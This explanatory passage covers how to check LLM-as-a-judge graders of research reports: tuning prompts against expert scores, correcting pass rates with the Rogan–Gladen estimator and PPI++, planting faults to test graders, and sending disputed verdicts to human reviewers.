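In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) present DeepResearch-ReportEval, a framework that scores research reports on quality, redundancy and factual support. Three experts scored 120 reports from one research system, and the researchers revised the prompts by hand until GPT-4o's scores came close to the experts' averages. With the final prompts, the average difference was 0.72 points for quality and 0.31 for redundancy, both on a scale from 0 to 4, and 0.29 for factual support, on a scale two points wide.

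These differences again come from the reports used for tuning. Fan and colleagues call them small but don't give the differences before tuning, or the differences for a grader that gives every report the same score. The quality figure averages five qualities, including comprehensiveness, so it could hide a larger error on completeness.

They then ran a second test, in which different models wrote three new reports for each of the same 120 queries and experts ranked them. The framework's ranking matched the experts' in 61.11% of cases. This percentage probably counts reports placed at the same rank, since it is exactly 220 of 360 reports and no whole number of the 120 rankings would produce it. Guessing would give 33%. The result is better evidence than the score differences because it comes from new reports, although they cover the same topics as before.

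Only the third study kept its test answers fully separate. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents open-source software for grading against rubrics and tests it on university students' chemistry answers, which averaged about 120 words. Gemini 3 Flash judged one criterion per request, with either no examples or five marked examples from the training data. The examples raised accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7% on 819 held-out verdicts.

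That gain of 22 correct verdicts is the difference between 54 that improved and 32 that got worse. Anyone who changes a prompt should count both, because a revision can improve grading on one criterion and worsen it on another. Rao and Callison-Burch don't claim statistical significance, since several verdicts come from each student's answer. Examples also don't help every model. In their test on chatbot conversations, removing the examples lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 2.7 for GPT-5.4-nano, but raised it by 2.1 for the small Llama 3.1 8B.

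An organisation with 90 marked reports could use 60 to revise the grader and keep 30 for a final test. If it tests every revision on the 30 and picks the version that does best, it is tuning the grader on those reports too.

The grader also needs rechecking when its model changes, and Menon and colleagues warn that providers may update a model without notice. Rechecking against a fixed set of marked documents takes little work, because only the grader has to run again. Another easy check is to reword the rubric or reverse the order of its criteria. Hong and colleagues tried both on their evidence-based system and found that its agreement with human scores stayed fairly stable.

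### Correcting a pass rate

If the marked sample shows how often a grader errs, simple arithmetic can correct its average. Suppose the grader passes 80% of the criteria in a large batch of reports. Suppose also that its *sensitivity* (the share of met criteria that it passes) is 0.95 and its *specificity* (another name for the detection rate) is 0.70.

Collot and colleagues' formula for the share of criteria that a grader reports as unmet can also be written for passes. If *θ* is the true share of met criteria, *q*<sub>1</sub> the sensitivity and *q*<sub>0</sub> the specificity, the observed pass rate *p* is

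$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for *θ* gives

$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1} = \frac{0.80+0.70-1}{0.70+0.95-1} = \frac{0.50}{0.65} = 76.9\%$$

Out of 100 criteria, about 77 are met. The grader passes 73 of those and 7 of the 23 unmet ones, for a total of 80.

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models and add a confidence interval. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the 95% interval is

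$$\theta \pm \frac{1.96}{q_0+q_1-1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{(1-\theta)^2q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\frac{\theta^2q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}$$

Here *n* is the number of verdicts in the batch, and *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>0</sub> are the numbers of met and unmet criteria in the human-marked sample. The first term under the root shrinks as the grader marks more documents, but the other two shrink only as people mark more criteria.

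Suppose the batch has 2,000 verdicts and people have marked another 200, of which 154 are met and 46 unmet. With the adjustments, the interval runs from about 70% to 84%. An interval that ignored the grader's errors would run from 78% to 82% and exclude the best estimate. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 marks produce an interval less than 10 points wide, but the corrected rate in that example is zero, and estimating a pass rate in the middle of the range usually takes more marks.

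The correction depends on several assumptions:

- The human verdicts are right.
- The grader makes errors at the same rates in the batch as in the marked sample.
- The grader does better than chance, so that the denominator is positive.
- For the interval, the verdicts are independent. If many come from the same reports, it is safer to use the bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random resamples, and to resample whole reports.

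The corrected rate is sensitive to the error rates. If the true specificity were 0.60 instead of 0.70, the corrected rate would be 72.7%, and at 0.80 it would be 80%. A grader may also catch one kind of fault easily and rarely catch another, so its specificity can change with the mix of faults. Correcting each criterion separately avoids much of this problem and lets the software apply the rubric's weights afterwards, but it requires more marks.

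The correction works for averages but can't repair single verdicts. For one report with 20 criteria, random grading errors alone would leave a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The corrected score also wouldn't show which verdicts were wrong, so a student or author would get no better feedback.

### When the human marks are enough

In the example, estimating the pass rate directly from the 200 human marks, without the grader, is slightly more precise than the correction. A third method, *prediction-powered inference*, starts from the human pass rate in the sample and adjusts it for the difference between the grader's pass rates in the batch and in the sample. A version called PPI++ chooses the size of that adjustment to minimise the error, and relies almost entirely on the human marks if the grader is weak.

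| Method, with 200 random human marks | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Correction formula | ±7 points |
| Human marks alone | ±6 points |
| PPI++ | ±4 points |

These margins are calculated for the example, assuming independent verdicts, and they fit the published comparisons. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the Rogan–Gladen estimator with prediction-powered methods, and PPI++ was more efficient.

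Lee and colleagues worked out when their correction is more precise than human marks alone. For a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity, both must be above about 85% even in the most favourable case, when half the criteria are met. If 80% are met, the threshold is about 89%. None of seven models was accurate enough for the correction to help on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

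PPI++ suits a random marked sample, but the correction formula is better if the sample deliberately contains many faults, as a test for rare criteria should. The formula uses separate error rates for met and unmet criteria, so it doesn't matter that faults are more common in the sample than in the batch. Lee and colleagues simulated this situation and found that the basic form of prediction-powered inference became biased while their estimator did not.

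Both can mislead if the error rates come from the wrong documents. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to exam questions with known solutions. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the grader.

| Estimate | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
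| Uncorrected grader | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Correction, shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Correction, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate marks for each model | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, the grader could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The grader's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 on Gemma's answers, where 1 is no better than chance, and 1.38 on Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates made the wrong conclusion, that Qwen did better, much stronger. Using separate error rates removed most of the bias but gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model did better. PPI++ was the only method that correctly put Gemma ahead, but it overstated the lead.

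An organisation that compares reports from two departments, or from two AI systems, should therefore have people mark a sample from each. Fiedler recommends publishing the grader's sensitivity and specificity, with their intervals, alongside any corrected score. If the grader is poor, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim rather than looking for a formula that makes the result look better.

### Planting errors

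Planting errors gives testers many faults to work with without anyone having to search for them. A tester takes a report that meets a criterion and edits it so that it no longer does, then checks whether the grader's verdict changes, already knowing from the edit what the correct verdict is.

For the school-meals rubric, a tester could take 10 sound reports and plant five kinds of fault in each of six sections, one per copy. That produces 300 faulty copies, 50 per section. The faults could include deleting the dates of data collection, adding a child's name or changing a total so that it contradicts another section. People have to confirm that the originals are sound and that each edit breaks the criterion, because a deleted fact may survive elsewhere in the report. These checks take far less time than marking 300 different reports. Grading the unedited originals as well gives the false-alarm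 rate.

The 300 copies come from only 10 reports, so a perfect result on them is weaker evidence than one on 300 separate reports. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. If a grader catches 90% of planted faults but only 70% of natural ones, using the planted rate in the correction formula would change the example's 80% to 82.4%, when the true figure is 76.9%. Planted faults are therefore best for finding blind spots, and the catch rate used to correct scores should come from natural faults.

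Sharma, Kenstler and Liu (2026), in *RubricRobustness*, applied this approach to two benchmarks graded by language models: HealthBench, with its medical conversations, and WildBench, which covers general questions. They damaged existing answers in three ways:

- *Reversed statements.* Scores fell sharply as more sentences took on the opposite meaning, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench.
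- *Irrelevant text.* Scores fell much less. Often more than 35% of the sentences had to be affected before a score dropped by even a quarter.
- *Removed parts.* The study's abstract and plain-language summary give no separate result, although this is the damage most relevant to completeness.

*RubricRobustness* argues that a trustworthy grader should lower its score whenever someone damages an answer. That is reasonable for overall quality, but a grader can apply a rubric perfectly and still ignore padding if no criterion forbids it, and deleting a sentence that no criterion depends on should leave every verdict unchanged. Random damage therefore tests the rubric and the grader together, so each edit has to break a particular criterion to test the grader alone.

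The tester can also keep the document unchanged and reverse the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) did this with 1,000 HealthBench conversations and answers from two models. A small model, Mistral-7B, rewrote each criterion to mean the opposite, and the researchers inspected the results by hand. The grader's verdict changed correctly in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for the other's.

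This test needs no human verdicts, but some of the verdicts that stayed the same when the criterion was reversed may have been correct. For example, a report that makes no recommendation fails both "recommends expanding the programme" and "recommends against expanding the programme". Strict negation, such as "does not recommend expanding the programme", avoids this problem because exactly one of the two versions must be true.

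### Sending only disputed verdicts to people

Even a well-tested grader will make mistakes in use. A common way to limit human work is to run several graders and ask people to decide only the cases where the graders disagree. *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides data for judging this approach, although its aim was to select criteria without experts. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro judged 4,052 pairs of a financial report and a criterion. Three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, judged the same pairs.

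| | Experts unanimous | Experts divided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models unanimous | 2,867 | 569 | 3,436 |
| Models divided | 245 | 371 | 616 |

Having people review only the verdicts on which the models disagreed would have reduced their work by 85%, from 4,052 items to 616. The experts also disagreed with each other on 60% of those items, compared with 17% of the rest, so one reviewer's decision may not settle a disputed item. If the same criterion keeps causing disputes, its wording probably needs work.

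The verdicts on which the models agreed were mostly right. When the models and the experts were each unanimous, the two groups gave opposite answers on 38 of 2,867 items, or 1.3%. Reviewing only the items on which the models disagreed would have missed all 38, along with any errors among the 569 items on which the models agreed and the experts didn't. Across all 4,052 items, the majority of the models differed from the majority of the experts on 9.6%, or about 388. Such a review could have caught at most 350 of these, but the published counts don't show the exact number.

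Graders can all agree and still miss the same thing, because different models make some of the same mistakes and may receive the same faulty input. For example, if the software cuts off the school-meals report before the sentence on schools leaving the study, all three graders will answer "not met" and nobody will check. A vague criterion or a missing attachment can also mislead every grader in the same way.

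People should therefore also check a random sample of the agreed verdicts against the full original document. Suppose three graders return 2,000 verdicts and agree on 1,700. People review the 300 disputes and a random 300 of the agreed verdicts, and find 4 errors in the agreed sample. That suggests about 23 errors in all 1,700 (1,700 × 4/300). If 1.3% of agreed verdicts are wrong, a sample of 50 would contain no errors about half the time, compared with about 2% of the time for a sample of 300.

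The sample should include extra verdicts on criteria that matter most or that almost every report passes. The second kind is easy to overlook. Luan and colleagues started with 14,450 criteria written by models and kept the 3,687 on which the three models agreed for all ten reports on a query. They then dropped 1,087 that didn't distinguish between the reports, including 1,056 that every report had passed. Removing such criteria makes sense for ranking products, but in ordinary grading, a criterion that every report passes may be one that the graders never properly check. Planting a few violations would quickly show whether they do.

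Running one grader repeatedly can also help identify verdicts to review. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) ran a model ten times on each answer and deferred the cases without a clear consensus. The remaining grades were more reliable, but the method took ten times the computation and left some of the difficult cases to people or stronger models. Repeated runs can all miss the same thing too, so a sample of the verdicts they agree on also needs checking.
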